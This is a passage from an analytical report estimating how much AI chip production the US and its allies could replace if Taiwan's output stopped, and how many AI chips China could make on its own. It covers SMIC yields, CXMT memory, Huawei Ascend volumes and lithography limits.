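If the 85% yield is for a chip of 1.1 square centimeters, Intel's process has about 0.15 defects per square centimeter. A processor of 8 square centimeters, about the size of one of the two dies in Nvidia's Blackwell, would have a yield of about 31%. When the smaller chip's yield was 65%, the larger processor's would have been about 4%. Designers can sell many imperfect chips by switching off the faulty parts, so usable output would be higher. Even so, Intel's process only recently became good enough for chips of that size.

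Intel's packaging could help sooner than its chip factories. Its method, EMIB, places small silicon bridges in the base board where two chips meet, instead of a full silicon layer under all of them. Intel has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Wei said in July that he welcomed the alternative because a shortage of TSMC's packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. His praise is more believable because he has little reason to promote a rival, but TSMC also benefits if the chips Intel packages are made from TSMC wafers.

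Samsung makes 4, 3 and 2 nm chips in South Korea and, unlike Intel, has made processors for outside customers for years. It has lost many of those customers to TSMC because its yields were lower. Its large new plant in Taylor, Texas, was delayed several times before Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips in 2025. Samsung aimed to start 2 nm production there in 2026, but a new plant usually takes a year or more to reach high volume. Samsung can afford to expand because it also makes memory chips, which have been highly profitable.

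Rapidus, a Japanese company, is much further from production. It has a 2 nm pilot line in Hokkaido and licenses technology from IBM. It plans to begin volume production in 2027 at a few thousand wafers a month and expand to around 25,000. No company has started with a process this advanced, so a delay would be unsurprising.

TSMC is building a second plant in Kumamoto, Japan. It originally planned to make less advanced chips there but now plans to make 3 nm chips. Tom's Hardware listed the project as stalled, but TSMC told investors in October that it was going well and would reach volume production in 2028.

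| Site | Late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4 nm, about 25,000 wafers a month | Gradual increase |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | Installing equipment | 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third plant | Under construction | 2 nm, probably 2028 or 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Preparatory work | Probably 2029 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second plant | Under construction | 3 nm in 2028 |
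| Intel Arizona | 18A in production | Up to about 40,000 wafers a month |
| Samsung, South Korea | 4, 3 and 2 nm, perhaps 40,000 wafers a month | Depends on customers |
| Samsung Texas | Starting up | 2 nm in volume from about 2027 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm pilot line | Volume production planned for 2027 |

### How much the allies could replace

Packaging capacity is a convenient measure of current AI chip supply, because almost every large AI chip needs packaging. TSMC expected to have capacity for about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. Each CoWoS wafer holds about 15 Blackwell packages, or 30 processor dies, and an ordinary logic wafer yields perhaps 50 usable dies of that size. The AI industry would therefore need about 0.6 logic wafers for each CoWoS wafer, or roughly 80,000 logic wafers a month.

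As a check, AI accounts for about 100,000 wafers a month of TSMC's 3 nm output. That figure includes chips other than AI processors but leaves out Blackwell, so the two numbers are close enough for a rough estimate.

AI companies could recover little of the lost supply by outbidding phone makers, because most phone wafers also come from Taiwan and would disappear in the same week. The allies could divert only the capacity used for phone chips in Arizona and at Samsung. TSMC makes some of Apple's chips in Arizona and could quickly switch that capacity to Nvidia designs that already run on the same process. Adapting an AI chip to Samsung's or Intel's process would take its designer one to two years.

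The table shows the assumptions, averaged over each year after a stoppage that begins in January 2027. Wafer figures are per month, and the percentage in brackets is the share that goes to AI processors.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona and Japan | 25,000 (80%) | 50,000 (80%) | 90,000 (80%) |
| Samsung | 40,000 (10%) | 60,000 (40%) | 90,000 (50%) |
| Intel | 40,000 (0%) | 50,000 (30%) | 80,000 (40%) |
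| Rapidus | 0 | 10,000 (50%) | 25,000 (60%) |
| Logic wafers for AI | 24,000 | 84,000 | 164,000 |
| Loss from poor yields and missing parts | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Logic, as a share of current AI use | 24% | 70% | 164% |
| Packaging, in CoWoS wafers | 8,000 | 45,000 | 125,000 |
| Packaging, as a share of current capacity | 6% | 35% | 96% |
| AI chips, as a share of current supply | 6% | 35% | 96% |

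The result depends on whichever is scarcer, logic or packaging, and packaging is scarcer in all three years. The allies would have enough HBM as long as South Korea's factories kept running. SK Hynix would lose TSMC's base chips, but it could return to an older generation of HBM or buy base chips from Samsung.

The packaging figures are the most uncertain. They assume that plants outside Taiwan reach about 15,000 wafers a month by the end of the first year. Over the next two years, capacity doubles annually, as TSMC's did between 2023 and 2026. After that it grows more slowly, because the first expansions use plants and equipment that companies had already planned.

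If packaging capacity were half as large in each year, the United States and its allies would replace 3% of current supply in the first year, 17% in the third and 48% in the fifth. If it were twice as large, they would replace 12% in the first year and 69% in the third. By the fifth year they would have more packaging capacity than they needed, and the supply of logic wafers would limit them to 164% of current supply.

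The allies would probably have more trouble finding clean rooms than lithography machines. ASML plans to be able to build about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027, and its largest customer would have stopped taking deliveries in Taiwan. If half of those machines went to logic plants and each handled 3,000 wafers a month, they would support new capacity of almost 130,000 wafers a month. But Wei says that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so a plant that a government ordered on the first day of the stoppage would add little before the third year.

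All these percentages compare future output with supply at the end of 2026, but supply would have kept growing without a stoppage. TSMC reportedly planned for 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by 2028, and the 45,000 in year 3 is 17% of that. The percentages also measure the number of chips, not their speed, and the first replacements would be older, slower designs.

The estimate would be far too high if a war spread. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a projection that a war over Taiwan would cut South Korea's GDP by 23% and Japan's by 14.7% in its first year, compared with 6.6% for the United States. Drops that large suggest heavy damage to shipping and industry. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* describes a scenario in which South Korean chipmakers also stop producing. That would eliminate most of the world's HBM supply. Arizona could keep making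 processors, but hardly any would have memory to go with them.

### What Arizona still gets from Taiwan

The estimate assumes that TSMC's American plants can run without their headquarters. The company develops each new process in Hsinchu and moves it to other plants through its One Team program, which brings factory engineers into development early. It also uses a central control system to give its largest sites the same recipes and machine settings, so a fix at one plant can quickly reach the others. Without Taiwan, the Arizona plants could keep using the recipes they already had, but they would lose most later improvements and probably much of the help when something went wrong.

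TSMC has often solved problems abroad by flying in its best engineers. Press reports in 2024 said that about half of the Arizona plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. In a stoppage, that reliance would partly be an advantage, since those people would already be in Phoenix. The second and third plants would suffer more, because TSMC would need hundreds more experienced engineers to start them up. Equipment makers could send some specialists, including those who used to work at TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

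Research would be hardest to replace. TSMC plans a research center in Arizona, but teams in Taiwan are due to begin trial production of its next process, A14, in 2027. If those teams stayed in Taiwan, the Arizona site might be limited to 4 nm and 3 nm chips for years. It could make 2 nm chips only if TSMC had already transferred enough of that process. The allies' most advanced chips would then come from Intel and Samsung.

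Another weakness is that TSMC's Arizona operation has fewer suppliers nearby than a factory in Taiwan. The Arizona subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce. Press reports linked part of the fall to a power failure at an industrial gas supplier that ruined wafers in production. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that Taiwan's supply chain was still unmatched (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*).

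### Why estimates of the extra cost disagree

Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in July 2026 that building a factory in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. Estimates of the extra cost of making chips there are far lower. Morris Chang said in 2022 that American chips cost about 50% more to make. In 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the extra cost of chips from Arizona at 5% to 20%, and the research company TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more.

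These estimates can all be roughly right because they measure different things. If Huang meant the building alone, his multiple leaves out the machines inside it, which account for most of a factory's cost and have similar prices everywhere. If the building normally makes up 20% of the total, making it 4.5 times as expensive would raise the cost of the whole factory by 70%. TechInsights compared the cost of processing wafers, and labor is a small part of that cost. Su was describing what a customer pays, and TSMC may absorb some of the extra cost.

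TSMC's costs per dollar of sales may be more than twice as high overseas as in Taiwan. In October the company said that its overseas factories would lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years. The effect is small largely because those factories are a small part of the business. If they bring in 5% of revenue, a two-point drop means that their margin is 40 points lower than that of the rest. Their costs would take up about 72 cents of every dollar of sales, compared with 32 cents in Taiwan, although the overseas figure includes the cost of starting up plants that have little to sell yet.

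The extra cost would matter little to AI companies in a stoppage, because wafers are a modest part of an AI chip's cost and buyers with no other supplier would pay double. It matters more before any crisis, because it discourages TSMC and its customers from building spare capacity they might never need. Stratechery argues that companies seldom pay for such insurance, and that they are more likely to support Intel or Samsung because TSMC cannot make enough chips for them than to protect themselves against a crisis.

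### Twenty months or fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives two very different recovery estimates. In one, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In the other, output stays at early-2000s levels for about 15 years. The post links to a report for the first estimate but doesn't explain what "catch up" means or what assumptions the estimate depends on.

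Twenty months is a plausible estimate of the technology gap, since Intel and Samsung both have 2 nm-generation processes in production and their main problem is yield. But it is far too short an estimate of the time they would need to match TSMC's volume. Wei allows more than 20 months for building one factory, and the world would need to replace some 400,000 wafers a month.

Wei gave analysts a longer estimate of about five years for customers to switch chipmakers. This covers learning the technology, making test chips, preparing capacity and increasing production. He was answering a question about competitors, so he had reason to make leaving TSMC sound difficult. Customers could probably switch faster in an emergency, with governments paying and several of the steps going on at once.

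The 15-year claim comes from a 2022 newsletter, which argued that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, that Samsung's and Intel's factories also depend on Taiwanese inputs, and that the lost engineering knowledge would take decades to rebuild. The newsletter did not calculate the 15 years from these points. A reader of the forum post noted that the Arizona plant has since begun production.

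The claim about output is hard to reconcile with where factories are. Taiwan has about 22% of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to the analyst Tom's Hardware cites on the destruction of TSMC, so losing all of it would leave 78%. Output could fall to early-2000s levels only if most factories elsewhere also stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials. Some would have to stop for a time, but most of the important materials come from Japan or have several suppliers, and a factory would need months or a few years to approve a substitute, far less than 15 years. The argument about engineers is stronger. Replacing a trained workforce takes a long time, so the allies could improve their chips more slowly than TSMC did long after they had matched its former output.

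A third estimate comes from a researcher at the body that runs Hsinchu's science park. In Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection*, he warns that one missile striking the park could stop production of new iPhones for three years and cut world GDP by 6% to 10%. TSMC has six major factories there, but it makes most of its 3 nm and 5 nm chips in Tainan, at the other end of the island, so a single strike on Hsinchu would badly damage research and 2 nm production without stopping production of most AI chips. Three years is a more reasonable estimate if the whole island's exports stop, though supply would probably have only partly recovered by then.

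Under the table's assumptions, AI chip output returns to its late-2026 level after about five years. It could take four if packaging companies expand quickly, or eight or more if TSMC's new American plants can't start without help from Taiwan. The outcome could depend on where TSMC's engineers end up. Having several thousand of them working in Arizona and Japan would shorten the recovery more than more spending on buildings would, but a blockade that stopped chips from leaving Taiwan might also stop the engineers.

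## What China could make on its own

China is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can supply its own AI chips. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines, HBM and the best AI processors, and Beijing discourages purchases of the Nvidia chips Washington does allow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero, and none of the H200s Washington had licensed had shipped.

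The test is only partial, though, because Chinese factories still run on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and many Chinese AI chips contain South Korean memory. China's output in 2026 therefore shows what a country can make without the best foreign tools, but it could make much less without any foreign tools at all.

Three companies matter most. Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most of the processors. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the country's largest DRAM maker and its main hope for producing HBM.

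### Fine patterns from older machines

SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. That is about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, according to a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap by Epoch AI. SMIC prints these patterns with immersion DUV machines, which are too coarse to do it in one exposure. The finest lines a machine can print at once have a width of about:

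line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's skill and can't go below 0.25. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so with k at 0.28 its finest lines are 40 nm wide and, with gaps of the same width, repeat every 80 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip repeat about every 40 nm.

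Chipmakers get around this by doubling the pattern. They print lines 80 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and etch away the original lines. Two narrow walls of film remain for every line, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm. Repeating these steps reduces the spacing to 20 nm. They then use more masks to cut the lines to length.

Every extra patterning pass adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and each new mask must line up with the earlier pattern to within a few nanometers. If repeated patterning added 40 steps and each ruined 0.5% of the chips, SMIC would lose 18% of its chips to those steps alone.

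SMIC's yields appear to be much worse than TSMC's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts them below 50% at 7 nm, compared with 90% at TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five of the large AI processors from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was usable. TrendForce described SMIC's older N+2 process as still its most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

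Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Under the simple yield model used above for Intel's chips, if 20% of the larger dies worked, 38% of the smaller ones made with the same process would work.

Low yields matter less for AI chips than for phone chips or ordinary memory, because the dies account for a small part of an AI chip's price. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* quotes an industry official who says that with so many exposures "the economics simply don't work", which may be true for those other products. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimeters, and an Ascend 950 uses two. If the wafer costs $15,000 to make and 20% of the dies work, those two dies cost about $1,050, compared with $350 at a 60%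 yield. Epoch AI estimates that the better version of the Ascend 950 sells for around $20,000, so the $700 difference is about 3.5% of the price.

Production time may be a bigger handicap than cost. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to learn from finished chips whether a change has worked, which limits how quickly yields improve.

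### How many processors SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, which they called conservative, then 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The plan then calls for 500,000 by 2030, more than TSMC's current capacity at 5 nm and below, though on a less dense process.

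Huawei may also have factories of its own. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that three new plants intended to supply the company could together surpass SMIC's comparable lines. The plants' ownership is unclear, and Huawei denies planning to build a chip factory.

This dispute matters less for 2026 than it seems to. Even 20,000 wafers a month with a 20% yield would provide enough processors for about 3.4 million Ascend 950s a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Huawei can't have all the wafers, because SMIC also makes phone chips and serves other AI designers, but there would still be more than enough for Huawei's AI chips. Patel and colleagues likewise concluded that HBM, not SMIC, was limiting Huawei's output.

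### From memory wafers to computing power

Epoch AI's model therefore starts with memory. It takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). At the end of 2025, CXMT was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that number to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

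The model converts these wafers into computing power in five steps:

1. It adjusts for timing. The SemiAnalysis figures are for the end of each year, and a wafer needs five months to become part of a finished AI chip. These two adjustments cut estimated output for 2026 by three quarters.
2. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT and supplies only Huawei.
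3. It subtracts the memory that fails in production.
4. It divides the usable memory by the amount in each Ascend, to get the number of chips.
5. It multiplies the number of chips by their 8-bit speed relative to an H100. For the Ascend 950 that is about 0.51.

For 2026, the result is about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips with 96 gigabytes of HBM each. A rough check supports this figure. Thirty thousand wafers a month is 360,000 a year, which the timing adjustments reduce to about 90,000. Huawei's share plus XMC's output is about 76,000 wafers. The 240,000 chips need 23 million gigabytes, or about 300 per wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's memory dies pass their tests and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25%. Each wafer would then need about 400 dies of 3 gigabytes, which is roughly how many would fit.

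Huawei makes far more than 240,000 AI chips a year because it has other sources of memory. The table combines Epoch AI's unit estimates with each chip's speed.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | South Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
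| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own median of 880,000 H100e. By the same measure, Nvidia will ship 23 million in 2026, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would make at most 6% as much as Nvidia.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. More than 40% of Huawei's total output depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

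The 1% figure for what China could make alone is a little too low because it leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which uses a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. With that chip included, Chinese parts could have supported about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. But the 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but moving relatively little data, and it is less suited to writing the answer.

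### Is Chinese HBM arriving on time?

News from late 2026 suggests that Chinese HBM is behind the schedule in Epoch AI's model. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the source. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (CFi.CN, 2026), an article on a Chinese finance site, cited brokers who did not expect large deliveries of the 950DT until the end of 2026 or early 2027. The brokers blamed limited capacity, not weak demand. They have an interest in promoting Chinese chip shares, so their admission of a delay is more believable than their praise for the chip.

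Huawei apparently doesn't expect the memory shortage to end soon. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the company told some customers its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If no 950DT with Chinese HBM shipped in 2026, Huawei's total for the year would fall by about 14%.

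Digital Today reports that CXMT will switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2026. If yields match those in Epoch AI's model, a full year at that rate would give Huawei enough memory for about 1 million H100e.

CXMT has good reasons to move slowly into HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that it earns much higher margins on ordinary DRAM. The documents for its stock market listing don't mention HBM at all. Stacking is the hardest technical step, because the thin dies crack, warp and overheat when CXMT bonds eight or twelve together. Wang and colleagues think CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die stacks reliably in mid-2026.

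Beijing could override the commercial reasons and order CXMT to make high-bandwidth memory on half of the 350,000 wafers a month it should be able to process at the end of 2026. At the same yields, Huawei's share would be enough for 5.6 million Ascend 950DTs a year, or 2.8 million H100e, about 12% of Nvidia's output in 2026. SMIC could supply the processors from some 33,000 wafers a month, which is within most estimates of its capacity. But CXMT would first need a lot of new stacking equipment, and Chinese phone and computer makers would lose half of CXMT's ordinary memory. Such an order is conceivable during a war or a complete trade split, but CXMT would need at least a year to carry it out.

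### Why more memory won't be enough

As the supply of memory grows, the weakness of each Chinese chip becomes the larger problem. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead over an all-Chinese Ascend supply into two parts, which multiply:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | About 200× | About 100× |

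Matching Nvidia's memory supply would close most of Huawei's gap in computing power in 2026, but in 2028 Nvidia would still have nine times as much. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have only 256 gigabytes of HBM. A version with more memory would have less computing power per gigabyte, and Nvidia could make fewer of them with the same memory supply.

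Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. By this measure, Chinese-supplied Ascends would equal 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is often the better guide to how many users a chip can serve, because a model spends much of its time fetching data when it writes an answer.

Huawei has since sped up its plans. Ma reported in the state newspaper Global Times (*China's chip push gains momentum*, 2026) that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and CFi.CN puts its 8-bit speed at twice that of the 950DT. The 960DT is a much better chip, but it needs three times as much HBM as the 96-gigabyte 950DT, so a fixed supply of HBM would make a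 third as many chips, with two thirds as much total computing power. While HBM is short, the earlier launch could therefore reduce the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes each year.

The custom memory that Huawei is developing has a similar limitation, because its extra data connections move data faster but don't add capacity. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design with 4,096 connections, twice as many as HBM4. Huawei will present the design in February 2027.

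Better processors are hard to make without EUV. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser than N+3. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple speed between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, so most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more of them in each package. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and Epoch AI estimates that the gap in peak speed per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027 and that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

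Epoch AI also made a rougher estimate for 2030, generously assuming that China would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above one forecast of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. The HBM wafer supply would then be 18 times what it was at the end of 2026. New entrants would contribute, including SwaySure, which is planning a state-backed plant in Shenzhen with Huawei, according to *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026). Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

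With that much memory, processors could run short again. The estimate assumes a chip eight times as fast as the Ascend 950, so Huawei would make about 3 to 4.5 million of them. If the extra speed came entirely from more transistors on the N+4 process, each chip would need nearly seven times as much silicon as a 950. At a 30% yield, Huawei would need roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month for processors alone. SMIC's planned capacity for 2030 would be enough, but its estimated capacity in 2026 would not. Better designs could reduce the number of wafers needed, but a delay in SMIC's expansion would make the 12–18 million unreachable even with enough memory.

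### The case for a higher estimate

Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about SMIC's capacity. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every processor. Those chips would amount to about 3.8 million H100e, four times Epoch AI's estimate but only 17% of Nvidia's output. That output would also require memory that China can't yet make.

Patel and colleagues also expected that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei avoided much of the expected drop by designing the 950PR around slower memory. It could do this again, but its published roadmap through 2029 includes no such chips after the current generation.

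Other Chinese designers raise the national total. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. They compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so their plans don't simply add to Huawei's. In Epoch AI's model, these other companies get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, Chinese chips with Chinese HBM would total about 1.5 million H100e that year, compared with 1 million from Huawei alone.

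Part of the apparent disagreement is about numerical precision. Tom's Hardware puts the Ascend 950PR between an H100 and an H200, whereas Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The difference could arise because the Ascend's peak speed with 4-bit numbers almost exactly equals the H100's with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but Nvidia's newer chips have one, so counting everything in 4-bit arithmetic would increase their totals too.

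Huawei's main strength is its ability to link many chips into large systems. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, so fast links let weak chips spend less time waiting. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips this way, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD is due to connect 8,192 chips, but its peak 4-bit speed would equal that of about 17 Nvidia B300 racks, which together hold only about 1,200 chips. The CloudMatrix already uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, although China has less trouble adding electricity than most countries.

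An Nvidia chip can communicate with any other chip in its rack at full speed. Huawei's SuperPoD groups chips into racks of 64, joins 16 racks into a pod and connects eight pods through another layer of switches. Distant chips share those connections and can slow one another down. Good software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the SuperPoD performs under load. Even perfect links would only bring chips closer to their peak speed. Going from 25% to 40% of peak would raise Huawei's effective computing power by 60%, a valuable gain but a small one compared with a 25-fold gap.

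For the years after 2030, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of processor circuits on another. Two layers from an older process could have as many transistors per square millimeter as one layer from a much newer process. Huawei is trying this on phone chips and reports 54% more transistors per square millimeter in 2026. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic should follow in 2030. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process, though such a chip would still use more power than one made on that process.

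Phone chips are an easy place to start stacking because they are small and run cool. If 70% of dies the size of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies. That would fall to one stack in eight for 400-square-millimeter dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, and to one or two in a hundred for 800-square-millimeter dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of this loss, but that isn't possible when whole wafers are bonded together, the method LogicFolding mainly relies on.

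TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that China could partly make up for weaker manufacturing processes by producing more wafers at SMIC and using advanced packaging. China has experienced packaging companies, but the leading suppliers of the bonding machines used in packaging are Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi. Export controls largely don't cover their products, and Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% earlier that year. A full two-bloc split would end those purchases, and China would have to rely on machines that domestic companies such as Naura have only begun to sell.

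### Chinese lithography machines

China has made real but early progress in lithography. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026), Potkin identified the state-owned company Aishengna as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines in series production. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first to customers including SMIC and CXMT.

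Suppose each of the 25 machines makes 100 exposures an hour for 60% of the time, and a 7 nm-class wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. One machine could then handle almost 900 wafers a month, and all 25 about 22,000, equivalent to a useful share of SMIC's advanced capacity. But repeated patterning demands exact alignment, which is likely to be a new machine's weakest point. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that making a handful of machines is not the same as making ones fit for high-volume production. Chipmakers could at first use the Chinese machines for coarser layers, freeing ASML's for the finest ones.

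China is further from making its own EUV machine. It completed a prototype in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), which relays a Reuters investigation. Former ASML engineers built the prototype by copying ASML's machines, using some parts from older ones. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made working chips when the report was published. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

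Even if the prototype produced working chips, that would not mean China could make them in volume. The Zeiss mirrors are the hardest part to copy, and the prototype also contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within the next decade.

News in October 2026 did not change this outlook much. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that a Shanghai start-up had shown an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese. The light source was three to five years from mass production. Its power is about 6% of what ASML needed for volume production, so it would expose wafers proportionally more slowly. Jo (2026) was similarly doubtful in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with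 ASML remains wide*. China could plausibly have a few usable machines around 2030, but it probably won't have enough to change its AI chip output until well into the 2030s.

### If foreign parts and service stopped

If the world split into two blocs and the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States, China could lose servicing for its chipmaking machines as well as sales of new ones. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long Chinese plants would then keep running. In 2018, Washington cut off Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, and its plant stalled after American engineers left. In 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, an established maker of flash memory, and its expansion suffered but it kept producing. SMIC, like YMTC, already knows how to run its machines, and such a company seems much better able to survive a cutoff than one that is still setting them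 up.

SMIC also has more spare machines than an EUV plant would. An ASML immersion machine that makes 250 exposures an hour and runs 75% of the time could make about 137,000 a month. If each wafer needs 50 exposures, 22 such machines could handle 60,000 wafers a month. Chinese chipmakers have probably bought well over a hundred, many of them for less advanced chips. The government could move machines to SMIC's best lines or strip them for parts, but China would then make fewer chips for cars and appliances. The lasers would be a weak point, because their gas chambers wear out with use and the main suppliers are American and Japanese.

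China could run out of chipmaking chemicals before it runs out of machines. It buys most of its best DUV photoresist from Japan, and a shortage would keep SMIC from finishing wafers already in production. Each wafer can take up to eight months to process, so a plant that starts 60,000 a month could have several hundred thousand at risk. Chinese companies make some photoresist for immersion machines, but SMIC would need months to adapt its process to each new product.

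Without imported tools, China's chip production would stop growing before it stopped altogether. CXMT still buys Japanese equipment to etch the vertical connections in HBM, and ASML made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 assume that CXMT and its rivals can equip many new production lines, and therefore that China can still import most tools.

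A reasonable guess is that advanced output would hold steady for several months if SMIC had enough resist, then fall by a third to a half over about two years, until Chinese tools and chemicals could replace the missing ones. If output started at the 500,000 H100e that Chinese memory could support in 2026, it would fall to about 250,000 to 330,000 a year. Large stocks of parts, which Chinese companies have been building since before the current controls, could delay the decline. Losing the staff and software updates that keep machines aligned could speed it up, because a 7 nm-class process that relies on repeated DUV exposures can't tolerate some errors that an older process could.

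## Mineral, gas and fuel cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

China has also withheld inputs from others. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for yttrium, scandium and five other rare earths, metals whose refining it dominates. In late February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. That cut off gas for power stations and helium for chip plants. Neither disruption appears to have stopped a leading-edge chip plant by late November 2026, although some companies further up the supply chain had to stop work.

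### What yttrium and scandium do

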